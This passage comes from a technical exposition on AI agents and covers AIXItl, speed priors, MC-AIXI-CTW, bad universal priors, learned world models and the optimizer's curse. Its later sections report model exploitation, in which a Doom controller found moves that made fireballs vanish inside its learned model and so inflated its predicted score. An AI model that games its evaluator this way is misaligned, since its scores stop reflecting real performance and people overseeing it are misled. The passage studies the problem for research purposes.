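Hutter's time-limited version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps per cycle. These programs are complete agents. Each reads the history and returns an action together with a number *w*, its estimate of the reward to come. AIXItl works as follows:

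1. Before the first cycle, generate every string of a fixed length and check whether it is a valid mathematical proof that some program never overestimates its value. Keep the programs for which such a proof turns up.
2. Discard any program longer than *l* bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs on the history. If a program has not answered after *t* steps, stop it and set its *w* to 0.
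4. Carry out the action that comes with the highest *w*.

Without the proofs, a program that always returned a huge *w* would win every cycle. The value is the expected reward under the universal mixture. Nobody can compute this value, but a proof can still show that it is at least *w*.

There are about 2^*l* programs to run, so each cycle takes time of order *t* × 2^*l*. If each program gets a millisecond, each action takes about 17 minutes with a 20-bit limit and about 4 × 10^19 years with a 100-bit limit. The search for proofs takes much longer still, because its time grows exponentially with the length of the proofs, and a proof about a program is usually far longer than the program.

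Hutter proves that, for every possible history, AIXItl's *w* is at least as high as that of any program that respects the limits on length and time and has a short enough proof that its estimates are sound. The theorem does not guarantee high reward in the real environment. It also does not guarantee that AIXItl will match a program that acts well but cannot justify its actions by a high *w*, or one that acts well but has no short proof that its estimates are sound.

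Another difficulty Hutter raises is that AIXItl may switch programs in every cycle. One program may steer towards a situation that only it can handle, and a different program may then have to continue, like a chess player taking over someone else's game halfway through. Although *t* limits each program's running time, AIXItl itself runs for vastly longer, so an agent with a real deadline could not use it. Its main value is in showing that the uncomputable part of AIXI can be removed in principle.

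### Speed priors: a penalty for slow programs

AIXItl ignores any program that exceeds its time limit by even one step. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a gradual penalty instead, called the speed prior. A prior is the set of weights that a predictor gives its hypotheses before it sees any data. In *The New AI*, he starts from the postulate that all data that no method can compute within time *t* should have a total probability at most inversely proportional to *t*.

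Filan and colleagues define a simpler variant, in which a program's weight is 2^(−ℓ) divided by its running time. Doubling a program's running time then halves its weight, as does adding one bit to its length. In the reservoir example, if the 4-bit program takes twice as long as the 3-bit one, its share is 1/5, the forecast is 0.34, and the agent half-opens the gate. If it takes four times as long, its share falls to 1/9, the forecast is 0.28, and the agent holds. But the slow program is still in the mixture, so one night of heavy rain raises the forecast to 0.45, and the agent then opens the gate on the next such night.

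Filan and colleagues also worked out how well each prior predicts and how long it takes to compute. In the table, "polynomial time" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the data's length.

| | Schmidhuber's speed prior | The 2016 variant |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a program | about 2^(−2ℓ) / running time | 2^(−ℓ) / running time |
| What it provably learns | deterministic sequences computable in polynomial time | these, and random sources whose probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time |
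| Time to compute, general upper bound | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Time to compute on sequences computable in polynomial time | polynomial | exponential |

On the deterministic sequences, the number of errors each prior makes grows only logarithmically with the sequence's length. For random sources, only the variant has a known guarantee, and Filan and colleagues suspect that Schmidhuber's prior has none. However, the variant has worse upper bounds on computing time. The same argument about a sequence that always does the opposite of the prediction shows that neither prior can be computed in polynomial time in general.

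A speed prior therefore doesn't keep an agent within its time budget, because it penalises the running times of the hypotheses but doesn't limit the time the agent needs to compute the mixture. It also builds in an assumption that the world is quick to compute. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* applies this assumption to the whole universe and concludes that short futures are more likely than long ones. A designer who wants an agent to care about the distant future would have to check that the prior doesn't make that future negligibly likely.

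### A working approximation from 2009

Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, the first practical agent based directly on AIXI. It is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows separately how much a simpler predictor and a limited search each reduce the agent's performance.

The predictor considers only rules that forecast the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, between 32 and 96 depending on the task. It averages over all such rules, giving more weight to simpler ones. A method called context tree weighting computes this average exactly, in time proportional to the number of recent bits used. This makes the predictor fast enough for the agent to use, but the agent does badly in any environment where forecasts depend on earlier bits or on a pattern too complex for such rules. Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound.

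The search replaces AIXI's long chain of sums and maxima, whose computing time multiplies with every step of look-ahead. In noughts and crosses, the agent has 9 actions and 19,683 possible observations, so even one step has 177,147 combinations before rewards are counted. MC-AIXI-CTW instead draws rollouts from its predictor and averages their rewards. It uses the results so far to choose which actions to simulate next, so promising actions get more rollouts. With enough rollouts, the estimates approach the values that a full calculation with the same predictor would give.

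The researchers first let the agent explore and learn, then switched exploration off and measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles. It did at least as well as two competing learning programs on eight small tasks. These are the resources it needed for near-optimal play on five of them:

| Task | Cycles of experience | Rollouts per move | Search time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |
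| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |

In Tiger, the agent faces two doors, with gold behind one and a tiger behind the other. For a small penalty it can listen, which correctly reveals the tiger's position 85% of the time. In Extended Tiger, the agent starts on a chair, can hear the tiger only while sitting and can open a door only after standing up. Both tasks need planning, and performance on them kept improving as the number of rollouts rose. On most tasks, 1,000 rollouts were enough for good results. Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game with three cards, needed little search but a lot of experience.

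Veness and colleagues also replaced the search with a simpler one that tried each first action and then acted at random. With the same predictor and number of rollouts, the average reward per cycle on Extended Tiger fell from 3.97 to −0.97, because random actions rarely continue a plan that requires listening, standing up and then choosing a door. On five of the other seven tasks the difference was 0.01 or less, which the researchers attribute to choosing tasks where an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

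The largest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent could see only its immediate surroundings. The game has about 10^60 possible states. The agent performed better with more experience and more search. It learned to find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when chasing them is worthwhile.

In theory, AIXI doesn't need a separate rule for exploring, because its formula already counts the value of what an action might reveal. MC-AIXI-CTW could not look far enough ahead to benefit from this, so it took random actions while it was learning.

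### Recent work on approximations

Recent work has extended the theory more than it has produced usable agents. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim, 2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that forecasts the total reward following an action without first predicting observations. Kim proves that AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible performance if its hypotheses include the truth. Every earlier agent with a comparable proof predicted the environment or, in some cases, policies. However, forecasting reward directly merges the predictor with the utility function, so an engineer can no longer replace one and keep the other.

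*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes computable algorithms in this area as still impractical, but takes them as a sign that, given the right algorithms, more computation and data should improve performance on a universal measure of intelligence. The measure, which Hutter devised with Shane Legg, is an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

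Some researchers see today's language models as approximations to Solomonoff's predictor, as the title of the 2025 paper on computable approximations proposes. The title of *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) denies this. The survey *Solomonoff induction* (2026) accepts that neural networks may favour simple patterns, but doubts that calling this preference a stand-in for Solomonoff's prior explains much. Networks make restrictive assumptions of their own, and the survey argues that these need to be identified and studied directly.

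The survey also reports a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth raised in 2023. Solomonoff's predictor depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, since a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Its defenders reply that all versions eventually converge on the same forecasts when the data come from a computable source. The predictor is also uncomputable, and they reply that it has computable approximations. Neth objects that they cannot give both replies at once, because for any computable approximation there is a computable sequence that it never learns to predict, so convergence is no longer guaranteed.

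### When the prior decides everything

For pure prediction, changing the universal machine alters the limit on the number of wrong predictions by only a constant, because one universal machine can run another's programs with a translator of fixed length. But AIXI's dependence on the machine can be extreme, as Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015, although Hutter had written in 2003 that AIXI depended on it "slightly".

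Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call their main example the dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, such as "never open the gate", they construct a legitimate universal prior that puts most of its weight on one environment and the rest on the ordinary mixture. That environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates.

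While the agent obeys, the two parts of the prior make identical predictions, so no evidence can shift weight from one to the other. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the ordinary mixture has about 0.048 of the prior weight, the agent can expect at most about 0.048 from deviating, because deviating earns nothing in the punishing environment. The agent will therefore follow the policy for as long as it expects more than 0.05 from doing so. A reservoir agent with this prior would never open the gate, so it would never discover that opening it is safe.

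The guarantee for prediction does not extend to an agent that chooses its actions, because it also chooses much of its data. AIXI's forecasts of its own policy's value converge to the truth, but its forecasts about actions it never takes may not. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward for every bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random.

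They also describe an indifference prior for agents with a fixed lifetime. This prior in effect scrambles the agent's actions with random bits before they reach the environment. The agent then expects the same result whatever it does, so every policy counts as optimal.

These results weaken the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. AIXI has the top score on the universal measure only if both use the same prior. If their priors differ, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and a policy of doing nothing can score close to the maximum. Hutter also argued for AIXI on the grounds that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that this is true of every policy, because there is always some environment that rewards that policy and punishes its rivals.

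No accepted definition of a natural machine exists that would rule out such a perverse prior, even if nobody would choose it. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind their examples are unnatural. Requiring a short translator to and from a standard machine only moves the problem to the choice of standard, and it may not exclude the bad cases either. For the 0.05 threshold above, the dogmatic machine needs a translator of just 5 bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The length of the translator in the other direction depends partly on how complex the enforced policy is, and "never open the gate" is a very simple policy.

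One exception is an agent that looks only one step ahead, which succeeds at predicting sequences because the threat of future punishment has no effect on it. Bayesian agents also eventually learn to act well in environments that let a patient agent recover from any mistake. Otherwise, the most promising remedy is to make the agent explore more than it calculates to be best. An agent called BayesExp does this, and whatever machine it uses, its average performance approaches the best achievable from wherever it has ended up. But it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous, and it can meet this standard even after falling into a trap, since nothing better is then possible.

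Leike and Hutter's result shows that bad priors exist but doesn't estimate how often a sensible designer would choose one. It applies well beyond AIXI, because other Bayesian agents that learn from reward can also have dogmatic priors. Accuracy on past data is too weak a test for choosing a predictor. A predictor can forecast correctly every night while the gate stays shut and still be completely wrong about what would happen if the gate opened. To detect such an error, the designer needs evidence about actions the agent does not normally take, which could come from a simulator, other reservoirs or a trial on a day when a mistake would do little harm.

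## Learned predictors and the errors that change a decision

No agent in practical use averages over every possible program. A practical agent needs a predictor narrow enough to answer many queries before each action, and what engineers leave out to save time affects which mistakes the agent makes. Engineers write some predictors by hand, while a *world model* is a predictor learned from data that simulates how a situation changes in response to actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, classifies world models by how they represent the world, for example as images or compact internal states.

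### Five kinds of predictor

A hand-written simulator applies known rules, such as the rules of chess or the laws of motion in a physics engine. It returns the complete next state, so it works with any utility function defined on that state. A query takes very little computation for a board game and a great deal for a detailed simulation of flowing water. The simulator makes errors where its rules are too simple or its inputs are missing. Common gaps include friction, soft materials and delays in a robot's motors, and computer-generated 3D objects often have no specified mass. Some engineers therefore use a physics engine for the part they understand and train a neural network to predict the rest.

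Other predictors generate images. Given the video so far and a series of actions, a model such as IRASim predicts the frames a camera would record next. It can link each action to its own frame, as *AnyGoal* (2026) notes. People can check the output by eye, and internet video provides far more training material than any robot laboratory could record. But generating images makes each query take a lot of computation. DreamZero, which predicts video and robot actions together, runs at seven cycles per second, which is too slow for dexterous work. The images can also look realistic but be physically wrong, for example when an object disappears after something passes in front of it. Most internet video has no record of actions, so a model trained on it learns which events usually follow others. As with the reservoir operator's records, these patterns can differ from what an action would cause.

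Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, predict embeddings rather than pixels. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a predictor uses the current embedding and an action to predict the next embedding. Training reduces the squared distance between this prediction and the embedding of the real next image. If the encoder and predictor are trained together without a safeguard, they can reduce this distance to zero by giving every image the same embedding. DINO-WM avoids this by keeping a pretrained encoder fixed and training only the predictor, a procedure that *stable-worldmodel* (2026) sets out step by step. The model in *LeWorldModel* (2026) trains both parts together and needs only one term besides the prediction error to keep the embeddings spread out. Its closest predecessor, PLDM, has a seven-term objective.

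A JEPA query takes little compute. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, while LeWorldModel's embedding of it contains 192. With the released settings, a planner scores 300 candidate action sequences in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 rollouts per plan. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, ran fifty episodes with this kind of planning on a laptop in 15 to 60 minutes.

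However, an embedding may omit something small but important, such as a thin obstacle, and people can't spot the omission by reading the embedding's numbers. The encoder can also fail on images that look normal to people. Singh first tested his models in a low-resolution copy of their training environment that was hard to tell from the original by eye. The copy's embeddings were 25 times farther from the training data than the training frames were from one another, and the planner did worse than choosing actions at random.

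MuZero, a 2019 program, plays board games and Atari video games using a learned model. After each imagined move, the model predicts the expected reward, the value of the resulting position and a list of promising next moves. It is trained only to get these right, so it doesn't have to predict the board or the screen. Each query takes one pass through a neural network. In Go, the model still worked well in searches up to a hundred times longer than those used in training, according to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). In Atari games, performance stopped improving at about 100 simulations per search.

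*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) reports that MuZero's model can become increasingly inaccurate for policies unlike the ones that produced its training data. This limits how much planning can help, because planning is supposed to improve on the program's current policy. With enough search, planning with the learned model beat playing without search in two simple control tasks, but not in the Atari game Breakout. Because MuZero's model forecasts reward, as AIQI does, an engineer cannot change the utility function and keep the predictor.

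An agent can also query a language model about what would happen next. The output is a description or a stated probability, and it can cover things nobody has written a simulator for, such as the fruit harvests in DeLLMa. But a large model has to generate each answer word by word, so 9,000 queries per plan would be slow and expensive. Barkan et al. and Yamin et al. found that the stated probabilities are often overconfident or inconsistent with one another. Language also describes shapes and movements poorly, and the Shanghai team warns that reasoning in words may be only loosely connected to the control of a robot.

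Several of these predictors return only one future. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to return the average of the possible results. If the reservoir is equally likely to end the night full or half full, the average is three-quarters full, which will not happen. Dreamer, another family of models that predict compact states, includes randomness in its states, so repeated rollouts can differ and give the agent a sample of possible futures.

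### Which errors reach the decision

Engineers usually train a predictor to give high probability to what actually happened, but the agent uses it to choose actions. A predictor can improve at the first task without improving at the second, a problem known as objective mismatch. If P̂ is the predicted probability and P the true one, the error in an action's score is

Σ [P̂(*w* | *a*) − P(*w* | *a*)] × U(*w*).

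Prediction errors that only shift probability between worlds of equal utility don't change an action's expected utility. Even an error that changes this score is harmless if the same action still scores highest.

Suppose the true chance of heavy rain is 0.45, so the reservoir agent should open the gate. If its predictor returns 0.90, the agent still opens the gate, despite the large error. A forecast of 0.39 is much closer to the truth, but it leads the agent to open the gate only halfway and lose 2.5 points of expected utility. At 0.33, the agent holds and loses 13 points. If the predictor is wrong every night about the number of ducks on the water, the agent loses no expected utility, because that number doesn't affect which action is best.

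Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turns this idea into a goal for training. The definition uses a standard step called a Bellman update. Take a policy π and a function *v* that assigns every state a number, as a guess at how good it is to be there. The update replaces the guess for a state *s* with the reward expected now plus the average guess for the next state:

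new *v*(*s*) = Σ π(*a* | *s*) × [*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × Σ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *v*(*s*′)].

The first sum runs over actions and the second over next states *s*′. *r* is the reward, *p* is the probability of the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if both models produce the same update for each pairing of a policy and a function from those sets.

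The larger the sets of policies and functions, the fewer models qualify. If the sets include every policy and every function, a model has to get all the rewards and probabilities right. With smaller sets, a much simpler model may do just as well, and Grimm argues that this explains part of MuZero's success. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) contrasts such models with ordinary ones, which are trained without regard to their eventual purpose and may use capacity on irrelevant details.

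A model can therefore lead to perfect choices even if it is wrong about everything that is not in the utility function and does not affect anything that is. Air pressure is not in the reservoir agent's utility function, but a predictor that did not use barometer readings would forecast rain less accurately.

### The same total error in different places

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested how much the location of errors matters. They built an 8 by 8 grid world divided in two by a wall with a single door. The agent starts on the western side and must pick up a key there, go through the door and reach a goal on the other side within 60 steps. The best route takes 11 to 13 steps.

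Twelve variables describe the state. Six are relevant: the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six never affect the reward or the relevant variables. They are a colour that stays fixed during an episode, a bit that flips at every step, and the coordinates of two moving objects.

The researchers made 48 of the 55 models by adding random noise to each step predicted by the true rules of the world, combining eight noise levels on the relevant variables with six on the irrelevant ones. The other seven were neural networks trained on recorded moves. The same planner used all 55 models, looking four moves ahead with the noisy models and two with the networks. It tried every sequence of moves up to that depth, scored the predicted end states with an exact table of values, made the first move of the best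 sequence and then planned again.

The researchers measured total error as the average squared error over all twelve variables in ten-step rollouts. They measured decision-relevant error the same way, but over only the six relevant variables, weighted by importance. Across the 55 models, the planner's success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with decision-relevant error. A correlation of −1 would mean that more error always went with less success.

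Two of the noisy models had almost the same total error but very different success rates. One had noise only on irrelevant variables, with a total error of 0.151, and succeeded 97% of the time, as often as a model with no added noise. The other had most of its noise on relevant variables, with a total error of 0.152, and succeeded 37% of the time.

Small errors in the relevant variables had no effect on success:

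| Noise per step, in grid cells | Success |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | 97% |
| 0.15 | 93% |
| 0.20 | 85% |
| 0.25 | 69% |
| 0.30 | 46% |
| 0.35 | 37% |

The planner rounds each predicted coordinate to the nearest cell before it looks up the value. If the agent is at the centre of a cell, rounding removes any error smaller than half a cell, but a larger error makes the planner read the value of the wrong cell. Noise builds up with search depth because each prediction starts from the previous predicted state. With a noise level of 0.10 cells, the error after four steps has a standard deviation of 0.20 cells, and a coordinate lands in the wrong cell about 1% of the time. With a noise level of 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.50 and a coordinate lands in the wrong cell about 32% of the time. The reservoir agent's thresholds at 1/3 and 0.40 work like the cell boundaries, since a forecast error has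 no effect unless it moves the forecast across one.

Which errors matter depends on the task. In a second version of the world, the colour determined which of two cells was the goal, and entering the other cell ended the episode with a penalty. One model had noise on the colour, and another had the same amount of noise on the flipping bit. Both had succeeded 97% of the time in the original task. In the new one, the model with noise on the colour fell to 82%, while the other stayed at 97%, even though its total error was slightly higher.

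The correlation of −0.84 is weaker evidence than it seems. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions depend on decision-relevant variables by definition. In the 48 noisy models, a single noise setting determines both the decision-relevant error and the success rate, so a close correlation is almost guaranteed. Among the seven trained networks, the correlation with success was +0.43 for both measures, which means models with more error tended to do slightly better. The network with the lowest decision-relevant error had been trained without the irrelevant variables, and it succeeded only 4% of the time because its rollouts drifted away from its training data.

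The researchers also knew which variables mattered because they had designed the world. When they tried to estimate relevance from data, about 40% of the weight fell on irrelevant variables, and the resulting measure predicted success no better than total error. Adding just one irrelevant variable, the fixed colour, to the list of relevant ones weakened the correlation among the noisy models from −0.98 to −0.45. Nobody has such a list for a robot that learns from camera images. The experiment shows that low total error does not guarantee good decisions, but it offers no ready replacement for total error in larger systems.

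### One-step accuracy and distant goals

A test with a fully learned model suggests the same conclusion, though the test has its own problems. Singh rebuilt LeWorldModel from its published description and code and tested it in TwoRoom, where a point has to move through two rooms joined by a door. The goal is given as an image, and the planner prefers action sequences whose predicted final embedding is closest to the goal's embedding.

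Singh compared three trained models on the same fifty episodes. In the table, a predictor that assumes nothing moves would have a one-step error of 1. A near goal is the point's position 25 frames later in a recorded episode, and a far goal is its position 100 frames later.

| Model | One-step error | Near goals, 50 steps | Far goals, 50 steps | Far goals, 150 steps | Past frames used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
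| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% | 1 |
| Original authors' version | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% | 3 |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% | 3 |

For near goals, success rose with accuracy, although fifty episodes are too few to confirm the differences. For far goals, the least accurate model did best by a margin much too large to be chance. Singh writes that choosing by one-step accuracy would have selected the worst of the three models for far goals. In his figures, the most accurate model came second, but its 20% success at the shorter limit can't be distinguished from the last-place model's 12%. Whether it was second or last, someone choosing by accuracy would have missed a much better planner.

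The two more accurate models failed by overshooting the goal. Given 50 steps to reach far goals in an arena about 192 units across, they ended an average of 117 and 123 units away. Random actions ended 111 units away, and the least accurate model about 41. The embeddings contained the point's position, since a simple linear formula could recover it almost perfectly. Singh suggests that an accurate model may make the planner favor extreme actions more strongly, and that the planner doesn't account for their drawbacks because it scores only the final position. He did not test this explanation.

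Accuracy may not be the cause. The two models that overshot used three past frames as context, while the one that did well used a single frame, and three models are too few to tell whether accuracy or context length made the difference. Singh's early version also differed from his corrected one in its learning rate and in how it received actions. He trained each version only once, so chance differences between training runs could also have contributed.

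The far goals are also unusual because they come only from episodes in which the data-collection program ran out of time, and it had solved just 91 of those 6,056 episodes. In another of Singh's tests, which was preregistered, the early version reached goals in the same room 39 percentage points more often than equally distant goals in the other room. With the corrected version, the difference was −6 points and compatible with zero. The finding about far goals may be just as specific to these three models. It is a good reason to test a predictor on the length of plan it will be used for, but it doesn't show that greater accuracy makes planning worse.

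### Rare events with large costs

Average error weights events by how often they happen. Expected utility also weights them by what is at stake, so a rare event with high stakes can have almost no effect on average error and still largely determine expected utility.

Suppose that an extreme storm comes on one night in 1,000, and that the dam then fails if the gate is closed, an outcome with a utility of −20,000. Half-opening the gate prevents the failure. At the noon forecast, holding scored 70 and half-opening scored 67. The storm adds 0.001 × −20,000 = −20 to the score for holding, which falls to about 50, so the agent should half-open the gate. If the predictor leaves out the storm, the agent holds and loses about 17 points of expected utility every night.

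This omission barely affects the predictor's measured accuracy. Its probability for the storm is off by 0.001, a squared error of one in a million. Overestimating the chance of heavy rain by 0.03 produces a squared error 900 times larger, but an agent that accounted for the storm would still correctly half-open the gate despite that error. A record of 1,000 nights has a 37% chance of containing no such storm, so the training data may not help either. The Shanghai team notes that the most important events, such as safety-critical failures, may never appear in a fixed set of training data. Traffic models that learn only from safe, expert driving tend to fail at predicting hazardous driving.

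In the grid world, Wang and colleagues trained a network on 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. Picking it up should change the variable for carrying the key from 0 to 1, but the network predicted 0.19, and the door opens only above 0.5. The door therefore stayed shut in every rollout, so the planner found no way to the goal and never reached it. The network's average error on this variable was 0.070, lower than the 0.080 of a network trained on a mixture of expert and random moves, which reached the goal about three-quarters of the time. The average didn't reveal the failure because the first network almost never encountered the key pickup, where its prediction was wrong.

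Engineers can find such failures by measuring a predictor's error separately at the events that decide the outcome. They can also give these events more weight in training. When Wang and colleagues gave more weight to key pickups and door openings, the error at those events fell to about a third, and success rose from 75% to 79%, a difference that could be due to chance. When all the relevant variables were given more weight at every step, success fell to 35%.

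Both methods require knowing which events are critical and having examples of them. Simulation can supply examples that are too rare or too dangerous to collect, but the predictor may also learn the simulator's mistakes. An engineer can simulate an extreme storm even if no record contains one, but must still estimate how likely it is, and the decision in the reservoir example depends on that estimate. With the same utilities, holding would be the best choice if the storm came only once in 10,000 nights.

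## How picking the best-scoring action exploits prediction errors

Even if a predictor's errors cancel out across all the candidate actions, an agent that always takes the best-scoring action tends to pick one whose score is too high, because overestimated actions are more likely to score highest. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote about decision analysis, which helps people and organisations choose under uncertainty, but the argument applies to any agent that ranks actions by imperfect estimates.

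### Overestimation by chance

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the proof. Suppose each estimate is right on average. Call the action with the highest estimate the winner, and the action with the highest true value the best action. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best action's estimate, and its true value is no higher than the best action's true value. So the winner's overestimate, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is at least as great as the best action's. The best action's overestimate averages zero, because the estimates don't affect which action is best. The winner's overestimate therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if errors sometimes make a worse action win.

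To see how large the effect can be, suppose every action is truly worth 0 and every estimate carries an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation *s*. If F(*x*) is the probability that one estimate falls below *x*, then all *n* estimates fall below *x* with probability F(*x*)^*n*. The average of the highest estimate is therefore

∫ *x* × *n* × F(*x*)^(*n*−1) × *f*(*x*) d*x*,

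where *f* is the density of a single estimate. This gives the following values:

| Candidate actions | Average estimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85*s* |
| 10 | 1.54*s* |
| 100 | 2.51*s* |
| 1,000 | 3.24*s* |

If the reservoir agent compares 1,000 equally good plans for the coming week and its scores have a standard error of 10 points, the winner will look about 32 points better than it is.

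The average overestimate is largest when the actions' true values are equal. With three actions whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, it falls to 0.54*s*, and the agent picks the best action 73% of the time. With a gap of two standard deviations, it falls to 0.21*s*, and the agent picks the best action 92% of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's correction (2007), which replaced simulation results that had made the effect look much weaker, such as an overestimate of 0.22*s* for a gap of one standard deviation.

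The overestimate is also smaller when actions share prediction errors. Suppose two actions are equally good and each estimate is too high or too low by 10 points with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the higher estimate is 5 points too high on average. If the errors are always the same, the average overestimate is zero.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician, stresses that the decision can be perfectly good even when the estimate of its value is too optimistic. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the action with the highest one is still the best bet. The bias can lead to a worse choice when the agent compares that action with one whose value it knows more precisely. Suppose the reservoir agent can also call an engineer, which is certain to be worth 20. If its 1,000 plans are all truly worth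 0 but the best-scoring one appears to be worth 32, the agent will choose that plan instead of calling the engineer.

When an agent looks several decisions ahead, the same bias arises at each later choice. The post describes a decision tree in which chance leads to one of many branches, and each branch offers two options with uncertain payoffs. Taking the higher estimate biases the value of every branch upward, so averaging over the branches still overstates the value of the whole tree. An agent that plans to choose again later can therefore overrate waiting if its predictions of the later scores are noisy.

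### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior expectation. Suppose the true values of actions have mean *m* and standard deviation *t*, and both the values and the errors are normally distributed. Given an estimate *v*, Bayes' rule makes the expected true value

*m* + *k* × (*v* − *m*), with *k* = *t*² / (*t*² + *s*²).

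The correction moves noisier estimates further towards the prior mean. If the prior and the error distribution are right, each corrected estimate equals the average true value of all actions with the same original estimate. The true value of the action with the highest corrected estimate will then match that corrected estimate on average.

When all estimates are equally noisy and share a prior, the correction leaves their order unchanged. Otherwise it can change the decision. Suppose *m* is 50 and *t* is 10. Plan A has an estimate of 80 with an error of 20, and plan B has an estimate of 70 with an error of 5. For A, *k* is 0.2 and the corrected value is 56. For B, *k* is 0.8 and the corrected value is 66, so the agent should choose B.

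Ben-Haim objects that the agent needs to get these probability distributions from somewhere. If the prior is too wide, some of the bias remains. Suppose *s* is 10 and true values have a standard deviation of 5, but the agent assumes 10. An estimate of 80 should shrink to 56, but the agent shrinks it only to 65, which leaves 9 of the original 24 points of overestimation. A prior that is too narrow makes the agent shrink estimates too much and ignore actions that really are unusually good.

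Hierarchical Bayesian analysis can reduce this problem by learning the prior's mean and width from the whole set of estimates. It depends on the actions being similar enough that data about one helps estimate the others. In online experiments, companies use the same data to select a change and to measure its benefit. For these experiments, Mudd and colleagues (2025) propose using a separate shrinkage factor for each one to make the results less sensitive to the prior.

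Heavy-tailed errors, where huge errors are rare but not negligible, cause a different failure. Suppose a bug adds 1,000 points to one score in 1,000, and all other errors are normal with a standard deviation of 5. Among 1,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the bug, in which case a candidate with the bug will be chosen. With the prior used above, the formula shrinks a score of 1,050 to 850, though the action is probably worth about 50. The formula fails because it assumes normal errors, which would make such a high score evidence of an excellent action. An agent that knew about such bugs would discount the score almost entirely.

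### Searching for errors

If the candidates' errors are random, as assumed so far, the winner's overestimate grows slowly, and going from 10 candidates to 1,000 only about doubles it. But many planners repeatedly adjust a plan and keep the changes that raise its predicted score. The score may rise because the plan is better or because the predictor overestimates it more. When such a search ends at actions that score well only because of prediction errors, the result is called *model exploitation*.

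*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an early case, in which an agent was trained for a level of the video game Doom where the player has to dodge fireballs. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the level. A neural network learned from 10,000 episodes of random play to predict the next image, in compressed form, and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a small controller entirely on this network's predictions.

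In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing at all in some episodes. When a fireball began to form, the controller could move in a way that made it vanish, which is impossible in the real game. The controller also had access to the model's internal state, which made errors easier to find. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this access to reading a game engine's memory.

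They then varied the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its predictions are:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the case as an agent learning to win the model's version of the game. But the largest gap in the table is poor evidence of clever exploitation. At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters fail to shoot no matter what the agent does, so almost any controller would get a near-perfect score. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence because they depended on particular movements that the agent learned in training.

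### More optimisation, little more progress

*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measures how the gap develops during a search, using a simulated four-legged robot that has to cross a maze. The robot's world model is a joint-embedding predictor with three levels. The upper levels choose subgoals and the lowest chooses movements. The planner starts from random action sequences and adjusts them in up to 90 gradient steps. Each step changes the actions slightly in the direction that most reduces the predicted distance to the goal.

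The researchers saved 720 situations, stopped the search at different points and executed the resulting plans in the simulator from the same state. They measured the executed error, which is the squared distance between the embedding of the goal and the embedding of the image the robot actually reached. It fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps, and was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. Over the whole search, the predicted error fell from 16.7 to 6.7 while the executed error fell by only 1.9, so optimism, the executed error minus the predicted error, rose from 8.6 to 16.7.

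A short equation explains how this can happen. Write the predicted cost of a plan *a* as its true cost minus the model's optimism:

C_pred(*a*) = C_true(*a*) − ε(*a*).

A gradient step moves in the direction that lowers the predicted cost fastest, which is

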